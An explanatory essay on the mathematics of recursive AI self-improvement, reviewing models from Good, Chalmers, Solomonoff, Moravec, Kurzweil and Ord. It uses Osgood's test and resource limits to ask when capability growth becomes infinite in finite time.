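# Whether AI research that speeds itself up leads to a finite-time singularity

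## What is the feedback loop, and what would count as a singularity?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do part of the research that produces better AI systems, which then help with the next round. This was speculation for decades, but AI developers now practise it in part. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), lists examples in which AI systems have found more efficient algorithms, helped to write their successors' code and run experiments on training methods. How fast the process can go depends on mathematics as well as facts about AI, because small changes in the assumptions alter the whole shape of the growth curve. Under some assumptions AI capability grows by a steady percentage each year, while under others the percentage keeps rising. In some of the cases where it keeps rising, the equations give infinite capability at a definite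 date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

In one round of the loop, a company's researchers might use an AI model to look for a better training method, train a new model with that method, and then use the new model in the next search. The new model can help more than the old one. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that research progress can make AI systems faster and more capable, and can also let a company run more of them at once. Any of these means more research effort in the next round.

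### Good's argument and the step he left out

The classic statement of the idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine "could design even better machines". Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

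Taken strictly, this argument shows only that a machine that designs better than its makers can build something they could not have built. That is one improvement, but an explosion requires a long series of them, and they must stay large enough to keep the process going. Ord calls the repetition implicit in Good's argument, and Good plainly had it in mind, since he wrote in his abstract that later machines "will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines". But he gave no reason to think that the gains would persist as the process repeats.

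The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the missing step in *The Singularity* (2010). He imagined a series of machines, each designing a successor that is more intelligent by at least some fixed margin. For the series to continue, an increase in intelligence has to bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis and considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument. He also described how it might fail. Perhaps a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next machine, then 2.5% in the one after, and so on. Those gains would compound to a total of about 21%, so the loop could continue forever without an intelligence explosion. Intelligence might also have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be much better designers.

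Chalmers needed the thesis to hold for only a hundred steps, not all the way to infinity, provided that a hundred were enough to get far beyond human level. This is a much weaker requirement than the one for a singularity.

The argument also includes no assumption about how long each generation of machines takes to design the next. If every machine took ten years to design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the proportionality thesis would hold and intelligence would grow without limit, but at slightly under 1% a year, so a thousandfold increase would take more than seven centuries. To conclude that superintelligence would arrive soon, Chalmers had to add the premise that the machines would run on hardware much faster than human brains. He treated explosions in intelligence and in speed as logically independent.

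### Kinds of growth

Most of the mathematics tracks a single number, A, the capability level of AI systems at a given time. It is hard to decide what A should measure. Ord observes that many recent models avoid this problem by using A to represent efficiency, meaning how much useful AI work a given amount of computing power can do.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so A's doubling time never changes. It can be slow, though people often use "exponential" to mean very fast. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would take twenty years.

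Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential, so its percentage growth rate must rise past every fixed level. If the rate climbs from 25% to 50% a year and stays there, growth is faster but still exponential.

Singular growth is more extreme because A passes every finite level before some finite date. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line at that date. The best-known example is hyperbolic growth, in which the rate of change of A is proportional to A raised to some power greater than one. With a power of two, the equation is dA/dt = kA², where k is a constant, so doubling A makes it rise four times as fast. If A starts at A₀, the solution is A = A₀/(1 − kA₀t). As t approaches 1/(kA₀), the denominator goes to zero and A goes to infinity.

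The table shows three curves that all start at 1 and grow by 25% in the first year. For the hyperbola, k is 0.2.

| Kind of growth | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (25% every year) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.95 | 2.44 | 3.05 |
| Super-exponential but always finite (25%, then 50%, 75%, 100%, 125%) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.88 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 14.77 |
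| Hyperbolic, and so singular | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 5.00 | infinite |

In years 2, 3 and 4, the hyperbola lies below the super-exponential curve that stays finite. Almost all of its growth comes at the end of year 5. It reaches 50 about five weeks before the year ends and 500 less than four days before. The yearly growth rate rises on both curves, so a rising rate doesn't distinguish them. Somebody with four years of data could easily mistake the finite curve for the one that goes to infinity.

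Growth is also concentrated near the end in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 hyperbolic model. In Thorstad's summary, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months, so all growth beyond the thousandfold mark happens in roughly the last three days.

Ord prefers the broader word "singular" because hyperbolas are only one family of curves that reach infinity at a finite date. Others do so more gradually or more abruptly.

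### Cycle time and doubling time

All of these definitions describe how A changes over calendar time, but they leave out the loop's separate cycles. Cycle time is the time from a better AI system to the still better system it helps to build. Ord calls it "generation time", a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In an epidemic, it is the average time between one infection and the infections it causes.

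Cycle time is easy to confuse with doubling time, which mixes how long a cycle takes with how much it adds. The relation between them is

doubling time = cycle time ÷ log₂(level after the cycle ÷ level before it).

Ord illustrates the difference with two loops. One takes one second and doubles its input, and the other takes two seconds and quadruples it. Quadrupling is two doublings, so both loops have a doubling time of one second, and measurements taken every two seconds would show identical growth. But in those two seconds, the first loop feeds its output back in twice and the second does so only once.

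This hardly matters when growth is steady, but it matters a good deal when growth accelerates. Suppose a research loop always takes exactly one year, but the gains get larger each time, so that A doubles in the first year, then grows 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold. The doubling times are 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and 1.5 months, and they keep shrinking toward zero. But A is still finite after four years, at 32,768 times its starting level, and it will still be finite after forty.

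A hyperbola can have the same sequence of doubling times as the yearly loop: 12 months, then 6, 3, 1.5 and so on. On the hyperbola, each time applies to a single doubling, so the times add up to 24 months and A becomes infinite at the end of the second year. In the yearly loop, each doubling time applies for a whole year, so the full sequence takes infinitely many years.

So a doubling time that shrinks towards zero is compatible with either outcome. A loop with a one-year cycle could produce the exponential in the table or, with rising gains, the finite super-exponential curve. It could not produce the hyperbola, because five cycles that each add a finite amount end at a finite level. Ord proves that a loop that works in separate steps can reach a singularity only if its cycle times fall quickly towards zero.

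### What a singularity in a model claims

People use the word "singularity" for several things. Chalmers distinguished a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He used the word for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Genewein and colleagues note that many people now call any rapid take-off of AI "the Singularity", including take-offs whose equations contain no singularity. A person can therefore consistently expect a "singularity" in the popular sense and reject one in the mathematical sense.

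In the mathematical sense, a model of AI progress has a singularity if A, as the model defines it, has a vertical asymptote at some date. Expecting the world to follow the equation up to that date is a further claim, and Ord doubts that anyone working on the subject makes it. They expect progress to depart from the equation first because of something the model leaves out. Chalmers likewise accepted that the laws of physics rule out endless improvement, but he thought machines might still go far beyond human ability before reaching those limits.

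A model can be useful even if it must eventually fail, as exponential growth shows. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially at first and then run short of food and room, so their number, A, follows an S-curve. The usual equation is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. If K is 1,000, growth proceeds at 99% of its unrestricted rate when A is 10, at 90% when A is 100, and at half when A is 500. Early on, a plain exponential is nearly exact, and it explains why the numbers are rising.

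Ord argues that a hyperbola, like an exponential, could describe the lower part of a curve that later bends. It would probably stop fitting sooner than an exponential, though not necessarily at a lower level. The hyperbola in the table rises from 5 to 5,000 during its fifth year, reaching 5,000 about nine hours before the date of infinity. If some limit stopped growth at around that level, the model would still be roughly right for almost all the time before the last few hours, when its predictions would become absurd.

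Human population has provided a real test. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That day has passed, but it was never a precise forecast. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that von Foerster chose his own birthday as a joke and that the calculation had a margin of five and a half years either way. Better evidence against the extrapolation came much earlier. *'Another Doomsday?'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the equation did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, but that population began to fall behind it around 1993 as birth rates declined.

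The fit up to that point holds in more than one data set. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, considers the match exceptional from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) uses data up to 2023 and again finds a hyperbola, beginning around 1700 and pointing to infinity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes it to the Industrial Revolution and the massive use of fossil fuels, and now predicts a peak where the old curve has its singularity.

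Thorstad takes the population case as a warning. World population growth accelerated sharply between 1900 and 1975, but the total rose only two and a half times, from 1.6 billion to 4 billion, and the United Nations projection he cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. He argues that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion must therefore explain why rapid growth would continue while intelligence increases by many orders of magnitude, because past acceleration is not enough to show that it would. That seems right, and it is consistent with Ord's defence of hyperbolic models. The same hyperbolic equation, with the same kind of asymptote, can describe growth by a factor of two and a half or a factor of a million before limits slow it. Genewein and colleagues regard the point at which limits would slow automated AI research as unknown.

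The problem is to work out which curves result from different assumptions about each cycle's gain and length, and how far AI research could follow each curve before the assumptions stop being true.

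## How did early models of self-accelerating computers arrive at a date for infinity?

Suppose that computer speed doubles every two years because human engineers put in two years of work on each doubling. Now replace the engineers with programs that do the job equally well and run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes the programs two years. They then run twice as fast, so they fit the next two years of work into one calendar year, the next two into six months, and so on. The total time in years is

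2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4.

The doubling times in years form the series S = 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + .... Halving every term gives the same series without its first term, so S/2 = S − 2 and S = 4. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years, and by then speed has passed every finite level.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in a 1996 essay, "Staring into the Singularity". *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005), a blog post, quotes a version in which computers match the raw processing power of the human brain in 2021 and reach infinity four years later, in 2025. In another version, in circulation by 1998, computers reach human level around 2035 and infinity in 2039. The feedback loop accounts for only four years in each case, and the rest of the date comes from a guess about when the loop starts.

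As in any hyperbola, the doublings get closer together toward the end. The tenth takes about a day and a half, the twentieth two minutes, and the thirtieth an eighth of a second.

The sum also assumes that the programs move to faster machines only when a doubling is complete. If they could use each small improvement immediately, speed s would follow ds/dt = (ln 2/2)s², the equation for hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2, and would reach infinity after 2.9 years.

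Chalmers calls this kind of process a speed explosion. After twenty doublings, the programs do a year's thinking in about thirty seconds, but they are no more intelligent than the engineers they replaced, so this is not an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's series reaches infinity through speed alone, which is why he called it pessimistic. In a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky (1998) described it as an illustration of positive feedback and said that it was not a plausible scenario, partly because nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever.

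### Solomonoff's model

Ord uses the same four-year series to explain the work of Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, but this simplifies Solomonoff's model. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) described artificial researchers becoming more numerous instead of faster. He argued that training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive, but copying what it had learned into a second would cost very little. After that, the number of artificial researchers would depend on how much hardware people could buy.

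His model has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, and x is the amount of computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. In the first equation, the community grows each year by whatever that year's spending buys. In the second, computing power per dollar improves at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff assumed that the price of computing halves every four years with human researchers alone, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733. Once machines have doubled the community, the price halves every two years.

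Dividing one equation by the other gives x in terms of c, and substituting the result into the first leaves

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

When c is large, the c² term is much larger than the others, so growth is again close to hyperbolic, with a power of two. For any positive R, c reaches infinity in finite time.

To find a starting date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would then have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about $100 million by 2025, so his model starts around then.

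| Spending per year | R | Years from start to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 | 4.62 |
| $10 million | 0.1 | 11.11 |
| $1 million | 0.01 | 21.51 |

Exact integration gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the time to infinity less than five times as long, because falling prices soon matter more than the budget. Solomonoff used the middle row as his example, which puts infinity around 2036.

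He acknowledged that this estimate was rough. The hardware would be useless without a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take 1 to 50 years to develop. In an afterthought, he added that he might have underestimated the cost of hardware equivalent to one brain by a factor of 3 to 10. He thought he had probably overestimated the number of brains needed by at least as much, since the parts of one large machine could share ideas far better than separate people can.

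Solomonoff didn't expect growth to become infinite, and he took the infinity as a sign that the equations were breaking down. He settled for growth of "at least 100" times in those 11 years. Even that requires the model to hold under extreme conditions. In the $10 million case, the model reaches infinity only six weeks after c reaches 100. When c is 100, a dollar buys about 8,700 times as much computing as it did at the start, and the price of computing is halving every two weeks. Solomonoff thought that technologies already in sight could supply several more orders of magnitude, but admitted that beyond them he had only faith based on past performance. He didn't discuss whether anyone could bring a new technology into production in two weeks.

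### How much feedback is enough?

In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described machines creating more intelligent machines on ever shorter time scales, but he gave no equations. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) modeled the process to find out how strong the feedback had to be to produce a singularity. He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for computing power, and at first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power, so that V = exp(W). If a fixed number of people add to W at a steady rate, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the long-running trend of steady doublings in computer performance. If computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to V, the result is a singularity, whether or not people also keep contributing at their old pace.

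Moravec soon decided that V = exp(W) was too optimistic. He had been imagining independent innovations, such as a sorting algorithm that halves the computation and a circuit design that doubles the number of gates in a given space, each multiplying the benefit of the others. But new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger stock of knowledge takes more computation. So he weakened the assumption. If V = W, growth is only exponential, but if V = W², the model still produces a singularity. He thought the square could arise if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge.

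Ord restates this result in terms of successive generations of machines. Suppose that each generation takes the same amount of design work and that the first takes a year. If the nth generation runs n² times as fast as the first, the design times are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to about 1.64 years. If it runs only n times as fast, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. That sum passes ten years only at generation 12,367, but it grows without limit, so the machines never reach infinite speed. Speed has to grow only slightly faster than n for the total time to be finite.

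Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reduced the problem to the general hyperbolic equation and found that as the power falls towards one, the date of infinity moves later but remains finite. For a quantity that starts out doubling every two years, a power of 2 gives infinity after 2.9 years, 1.1 after 29 years and 1.01 after 289 years. With a power of 1.01, the percentage growth rate would be only 7% higher after a thousandfold increase than at the start. Measurements of technological progress would probably not be good enough to distinguish that curve from an exponential, which has no date for infinity.

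### Kurzweil's objection

Moravec's second set of equations came out of a discussion with Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technology shows "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. But according to Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), he saw no theoretical reason for knowledge to feed back on itself so strongly that its growth would depend on knowledge raised to a power above one. He reasoned from the value of a network. If the internet doubles in size, it serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of its size. The total value is therefore proportional to n log n, well below the n² in a common rule of thumb. Used as a growth equation, n log n gives a double exponential, which does not reach infinity in finite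 time.

His other reason was that infinite knowledge seemed too unlikely, so he tentatively ruled out any equation that led to it. This is the weaker argument, because it would also rule out his own curve. A quantity that starts out doubling every two years and follows the double exponential in Moravec's notes grows by a factor of 10⁴³ in a little over thirteen years. By Sandberg's figures, that is roughly the number of bits that physics allows a one-kilogram system a metre in size to hold. Growth along either curve would therefore have to stop in a finite world, with the double exponential lasting only about ten years longer than the hyperbola.

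The argument about networks concerns the mechanism, but it depends on details that nobody has measured. In Kurzweil's earlier model, knowledge grows in proportion to the product of itself and the world's computing resources, and those resources grow exponentially regardless of knowledge. Sandberg questions this independence, since more knowledge should produce a richer economy that builds more computers. He concludes that any such feedback would bring the singularity back. That is slightly too strong, because logarithmic feedback would not, though computing resources that grew with even the tenth root of knowledge would be enough.

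Sandberg sorts the uses of "technological singularity" into nine kinds, the ninth being infinite progress in finite time. He puts the models of Solomonoff and of Vinge and Moravec in this category, as well as under accelerating change and self-improving technology. He doesn't classify any of them as an intelligence explosion, which fits, because none of their equations includes a term for a researcher's intelligence. He also thinks singularities in growth models are unremarkable, because they appear in almost any model with increasing returns, and that it matters more whether a model closely connected to reality has one.

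### Effort, factories and the shortest possible cycle

The economist Robin Hanson questioned early on whether the models were realistic, in a debate on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He challenged the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If that were true, he argued, doubling the number of computer researchers next year would halve the doubling time, and he didn't think anyone expected that. As far as he knew, doubling times over the previous half-century hadn't shortened in proportion to the number of researchers either, though he asked whether anyone had figures. His objection applies equally to Solomonoff, whose second equation assumes the same proportionality.

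The date depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling instead takes q times as much work as the one before, while the programs still run twice as fast each time, then each doubling takes q/2 times as long as the last, and the four-year sum becomes 4/(2 − q) years.

| Work for each doubling, relative to the one before (q) | Years to infinity |
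|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 1.25 | 5.3 |
| 1.5 | 8 |
| 1.75 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 40 |
| 2 | never |

At q = 2, the extra speed exactly offsets the extra difficulty, so every doubling takes two years and growth is exponential. Above that, progress slows down. The outcome therefore depends on q, which the early models simply set to one. They also assumed an endless supply of doublings. Leitl (1996), replying to Yudkowsky on the same list, thought the supply was already running short because memory bandwidth was hardly rising and the limits of chip printing were in sight.

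A second assumption is that research consists entirely of thinking. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 debate, noted that engineers already used each generation of chips to design and simulate the next. Computers had therefore been doing part of the work of improving computers for years, and the result was steady doubling. This counts against the idea that progress speeds up in step with the computers, though it doesn't settle what would happen if machines did all the work. Yudkowsky later adopted a similar view. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagined giving engineers at the chip maker Intel sealed computers from ten years in the future, and dismissed the idea that Moore's law would then run ten times as fast.

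Chips have to be manufactured, and a factory doesn't run faster because its designers think faster. Suppose that each doubling in Yudkowsky's series also requires six months of manufacturing and testing, which no amount of computing can shorten. The research time still adds up to no more than four years, but manufacturing and testing add half a year per doubling. A thousandfold speed-up, or ten doublings, then takes about 9 years, and a millionfold speed-up takes about 14. After the first few doublings, growth becomes exponential, with speed doubling roughly every six months.

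Any delay that cannot shrink, however short, prevents the singularity, but a very short one hardly slows the growth before the predicted date. If no doubling could take less than a day, the first ten doublings would take as long as in the original series, and each later one would take a day. Computers would still be a million times faster after four years and nine days.

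## When does a continuous growth equation reach infinity in a finite time?

Most models of the loop ignore delays. They assume that AI systems use each small improvement as soon as they find it, so that A rises smoothly at a rate that depends only on A itself. Economists usually write this as

dA/dt = kA^p

where k is a positive constant and p is the feedback exponent. Doubling A multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^p, which is 1.41 if p is 0.5 and 2 if p is 1. The percentage growth rate is kA^(p−1), which falls as A rises when p is below 1 and climbs when p is above 1.

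### Solving the power law

Moving every A to one side and integrating from a starting level A₀ gives, for any p other than 1,

A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt.

When p is exactly 1, the integral is a logarithm and the solution is the exponential A = A₀e^(kt).

When p is below 1, A eventually grows like t raised to the power 1/(1−p). This growth is linear for p = 0, quadratic for p = 0.5 and like t¹⁰ for p = 0.9. Even for p = 0.999, where A grows like t¹⁰⁰⁰, it eventually grows more slowly than any increasing exponential.

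When p is above 1, the left-hand side is one divided by a positive power of A. It starts at A₀^(1−p) and falls by (p−1)k every year. When it hits zero, A is infinite, so the date of infinity is

t* = A₀^(1−p) / (k(p−1)).

If A starts at 1, k is 0.5 and p is 1.5, then t* = 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4 years, and A = 1/(1 − t/4)². The table compares this case with two other values of p, using the same k and starting value.

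| p | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 7.39 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.78 | 4.00 | 16.00 | infinite |

The formula also gives the time left from any later level. For p = 1.5 in this example, it is 4/√A years, so each quadrupling takes half of the remaining time. Growth from 1 to 4 takes two years, from 4 to 16 one year, and from 16 to 64 six months. In terms of the current growth rate g, the time left is 1/(g(p−1)). A system improving at a continuous rate of 50% a year has 4 years left if p is 1.5, but 40 years if p is 1.05.

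Real progress wouldn't follow a power law exactly. Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, turn the formula into a bound that allows for this. If capability always rises at least as fast as kA^p, with p above 1, it must reach infinity by t* at the latest, because it can never fall behind the hyperbola that starts at the same level. If it never rises faster than some fixed multiple of A, it stays finite at every date. When the lower bound applies only above some threshold, the countdown starts once capability gets there. (The formula they print for that case gives a negative time.)

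### Feedback that does not explode

A feedback loop can operate at every moment and still have a p well below 1. The computer scientist Aaron Roth shows this in *Takeoff speed simple asymptotics in a toy model*. In his model, research accumulates at a rate equal to the AI system's intelligence, I, so a more intelligent system always does research faster. Intelligence is in turn some function of the total research so far, R.

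If I = R, growth is exponential. If returns diminish, with I = R^a and a below 1, the model becomes the power law above with p = 2 − 1/a. For a = 2/3, p is 0.5 and intelligence grows as the square of time. For a = 1/2, p is 0 and intelligence grows linearly, because the extra research effort exactly offsets the diminishing returns. For a = 1/3, progress slows. If intelligence grows only as the logarithm of research, it is still below 17 after a million time steps. Roth concludes that even an exponential explosion requires AI design to have no diminishing returns, which he considers unlikely and contrary to experience.

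But this depends on what "no diminishing returns" means. When I = R, every discovery adds the same absolute amount, so a discovery that would make the first system 10% better makes a system ten times as good only 1% better. A commenter on the post objected that it is nearly as natural to expect each discovery to bring a constant percentage gain. Roth agreed that multiplicative gains made linear feedback more plausible and said he hadn't thought of this. In his model, multiplicative gains would produce more than linear feedback, because intelligence would be exponential in research. That would make p equal to 2, and growth would reach infinity in a finite time.

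A story by the blogger Scott Alexander, which Roth quotes, shows how much this matters. An AI system makes a breakthrough every nine days at first, and each one makes it 10% faster. The waits are 9 days, 9/1.1 days, 9/1.21 days and so on, which add up to 99 days, so the growth is faster than exponential, although Alexander calls it exponential. If the system starts on 1 January, its speed becomes infinite on 10 April, and eleven seconds before that it is making one breakthrough a second. If each breakthrough instead added 10% of the *original* speed, the system would have made 19 breakthroughs by 10 April and would be running 2.9 times as fast as at the start. Its speed would keep doubling about every two months indefinitely.

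Both versions describe a machine that improves itself and speeds up each time. Choosing between them requires evidence on the returns to AI research.

### The test for any growth equation

The power law is convenient, but nothing guarantees that AI research follows one. In the general case, dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function. At level A, a small rise dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times over the whole climb gives

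t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

If this integral is finite, A reaches infinity at that date; otherwise, A never reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord calls the requirement that the integral be finite the blow-up condition, and mathematicians call it Osgood's test, after W. F. Osgood, who published the result in 1898. For f(A) = kA^p, the integral reproduces the formula for t* when p is above 1 and is infinite otherwise.

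The test also requires f to be positive at every level from A₀ upwards, because A cannot grow past a level where its growth rate is zero. In Solomonoff's model, the growth rate is zero at the start if there is no spending on artificial researchers, and the research community then stays the same size forever.

Even a severe temporary slowdown doesn't prevent a singularity. Suppose that f(A) = A², with time in years, except that an obstacle limits growth to one unit a year between levels 100 and 200. Crossing that stretch takes a century instead of two days, but the total time is still finite. Conversely, a long run of hyperbolic growth doesn't guarantee a singularity. If f(A) is A² up to a level of one million and then a million times A, growth is exponential from that level on, and A is finite at every date. Starting from 1, A reaches a million in just under a year and then doubles every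 22 seconds, so the absence of a singularity would hardly matter to people living through it.

### Between exponential and singular

Among power laws, every curve that is faster than exponential is singular. The simplest exception outside that family is f(A) = A log A, using the natural logarithm. Its percentage growth rate is log A, which rises past every fixed level, so growth is super-exponential. Ord gives the solution as A = A₀^(e^t), a double exponential. Starting from 2, with time in years, A is 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and about 3 × 10¹⁶ after four. It is always finite. (A has to start above 1. Since log 1 is zero, a system that started at 1 would stay there.)

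On this curve, the first doubling of A takes 0.69 years, the next three take 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 years, and the nth takes roughly 1/n years. A never reaches infinity because the sum of these times grows without limit, even though the times themselves shrink towards zero. The same is true of the design times 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on in the restatement of Moravec's model. But the sum grows very slowly, so A still grows fast. It increases a thousandfold in 2.4 years and a millionfold in 3.0 years, and it doubles a million times within 14 years.

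For f(A) = A(log A)², the first four doubling times are 0.72, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.07 years, and the nth is roughly proportional to 1/n². All the doubling times add up to 1.44 years, so A reaches infinity in a finite time. The following table, adapted from Ord's longer one, shows how A grows in the long run or as t approaches t*, leaving out constants.

| f(A) | Growth of A | Singular? |
|---|---|---|
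| constant | t | No |
| √A | t² | No |
| A | e^t | No |
| A log A | e^(e^t) | No |
| A log A log(log A) | triple exponential | No |
| A(log A)² | e^(1/(t*−t)) | Yes |
| A^1.001 | 1/(t*−t)^1000 | Yes |
| A² | 1/(t*−t) | Yes |
| e^A | −log(t*−t) | Yes |

The table lists f from slowest to fastest, but among the singular cases a slower f produces a *higher* curve near the date of infinity, t*. A(log A)² only just passes the test, yet its curve ends up above every hyperbola with the same t*. With time in years, it overtakes the curve for A^1.001 about half an hour before t*. Its growth is also less concentrated at the end. Starting from 2, it reaches a thousand times its starting level 48 days before t*, whereas the A² curve gets there only about four hours before.

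The curve for e^A lags behind every hyperbola until the last instant, when both reach infinity. One second before that, it stands at 17, while the A² curve is at about 32 million. The two equations can also describe the same process. In Moravec's first model, where computer speed is exponential in knowledge, knowledge follows the e^A row and speed follows the A² row, and both reach infinity on the same date.

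No single function separates the equations that reach infinity in a finite time from those that don't. Multiplying A log A by log(log A) gives a triple exponential, multiplying by a further logarithm gives a quadruple exponential, and so on without end. None of these reaches infinity in a finite time, but any of them would if its last factor were raised to a power even slightly above 1.

### How likely is the zone in between?

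The zone looks negligible if you start from the power law. Economists call exponential growth a knife-edge case because it requires p to be exactly 1, and no value of p produces double exponential growth. Ord replies that this argument depends mostly on the choice of equation. Anyone unsure which function describes AI research should give some probability to A log A, which makes the zone a little larger than it seemed.

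Ord also explains how such a function could arise. Suppose there are A AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to log A because they benefit slightly from one another's work. The total rate of progress is then proportional to A log A. After making this argument, Ord found that Kurzweil's argument about the value of networks has the same structure.

However, if new ideas get even slightly harder to find as A rises, f might be A^0.99 log A, and A would eventually grow more slowly than an exponential. With slightly increasing returns, such as A^1.01 log A, A reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord accepts that diminishing returns or duplicated effort could easily push a process out of the zone. If the model were purely continuous, he would regard the zone as little more than an interesting footnote.

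Even small diminishing returns eventually make the percentage growth rate fall, but A may have to grow enormously first. If A grows at the rate f(A) = A^0.99 log A, its percentage growth rate keeps rising until A reaches about 10⁴³, and then falls. With A^0.9 log A the peak comes when A is about 22,000, and with A^0.5 log A when A is only 7. So a loop with very weak diminishing returns could look like a double exponential over any range that matters, although in the long run it belongs in a slower class. Only a narrow range of equations gives double-exponential growth in the long run, but a much wider range can approximate it over the next few orders of magnitude.

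### Resources and physical limits

A loop can also grow double-exponentially with no logarithm in its equation if outside resources multiply the feedback. Kurzweil's model in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), where computing resources grow independently of knowledge, works this way. If knowledge starts growing at 10% a year and resources double annually, the growth rate of knowledge is 20% after one year, 40% after two and 320% after five. Both knowledge and its growth rate remain finite at every date.

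In *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations*, Ceballos-Lira, Macías-Díaz and Villa (2010) extend Osgood's test to equations of the form dA/dt = a(t)b(A), where a(t) changes over time independently of A. They prove that A reaches infinity at a finite date only if the integral of 1/b(A) from A₀ to infinity is less than the integral of a(t) over all future time.

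In the earlier example with p = 1.5, A becomes infinite once the supply of resources adds up to 2, which takes four years at a constant 0.5 a year. If the supply starts at 0.5 a year but shrinks at a continuous rate of 20% a year, it adds up to 2.5 over all time, and A becomes infinite after eight years. If it shrinks at 30% a year, the total is only 1.67, and A levels off at 36. Declining resources can therefore keep A finite even when the feedback exponent is well above 1.

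Anbar Jafari and colleagues consider resources that stay below a ceiling. They split the rate of improvement into a capability factor, which depends on how good the system already is, and a service rate, which depends on its hardware. Electrical power, data transfer and memory bandwidth each limit the service rate. They derive the power limit from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At room temperature, a one-gigawatt data centre could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. They prove that if the service rate is finite and the capability factor fails the blow-up condition, capability cannot become infinite at a finite date.

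If the capability factor is proportional to A^p, a limit on power rules out a singularity only when p is at most 1. If the factor is A², a data centre with a fixed power supply still has a singularity in this model, because each unit of energy produces more improvement as the system gets better. Models of a software intelligence explosion assume this kind of gain from a fixed stock of chips. A power ceiling would rule out a singularity if there were also a limit to how much improvement one operation could produce, however capable the system, because growth would then be at most linear.

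Ceilings have more effect when the feedback depends partly on hardware. In the framework of Anbar Jafari and colleagues, the total exponent is the sum of contributions from software and from computing power, data and energy that grow with capability. Suppose software contributes 0.8, and better AI systems bring in enough money for new chips to add 0.3. The total is then 1.1, so A reaches infinity in a finite time. Once a shortage of electricity stops the supply of chips from growing, the exponent falls to 0.8, and A grows only like the fifth power of time.

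In one of the paper's case studies, capital reaches infinity at a finite date. The paper concludes that capability stays finite as long as p is at most 1, but this is wrong when p is 1. Capability then grows exponentially in the accumulated service rate, which by the paper's own calculation becomes infinite on the same date, so capability does too.

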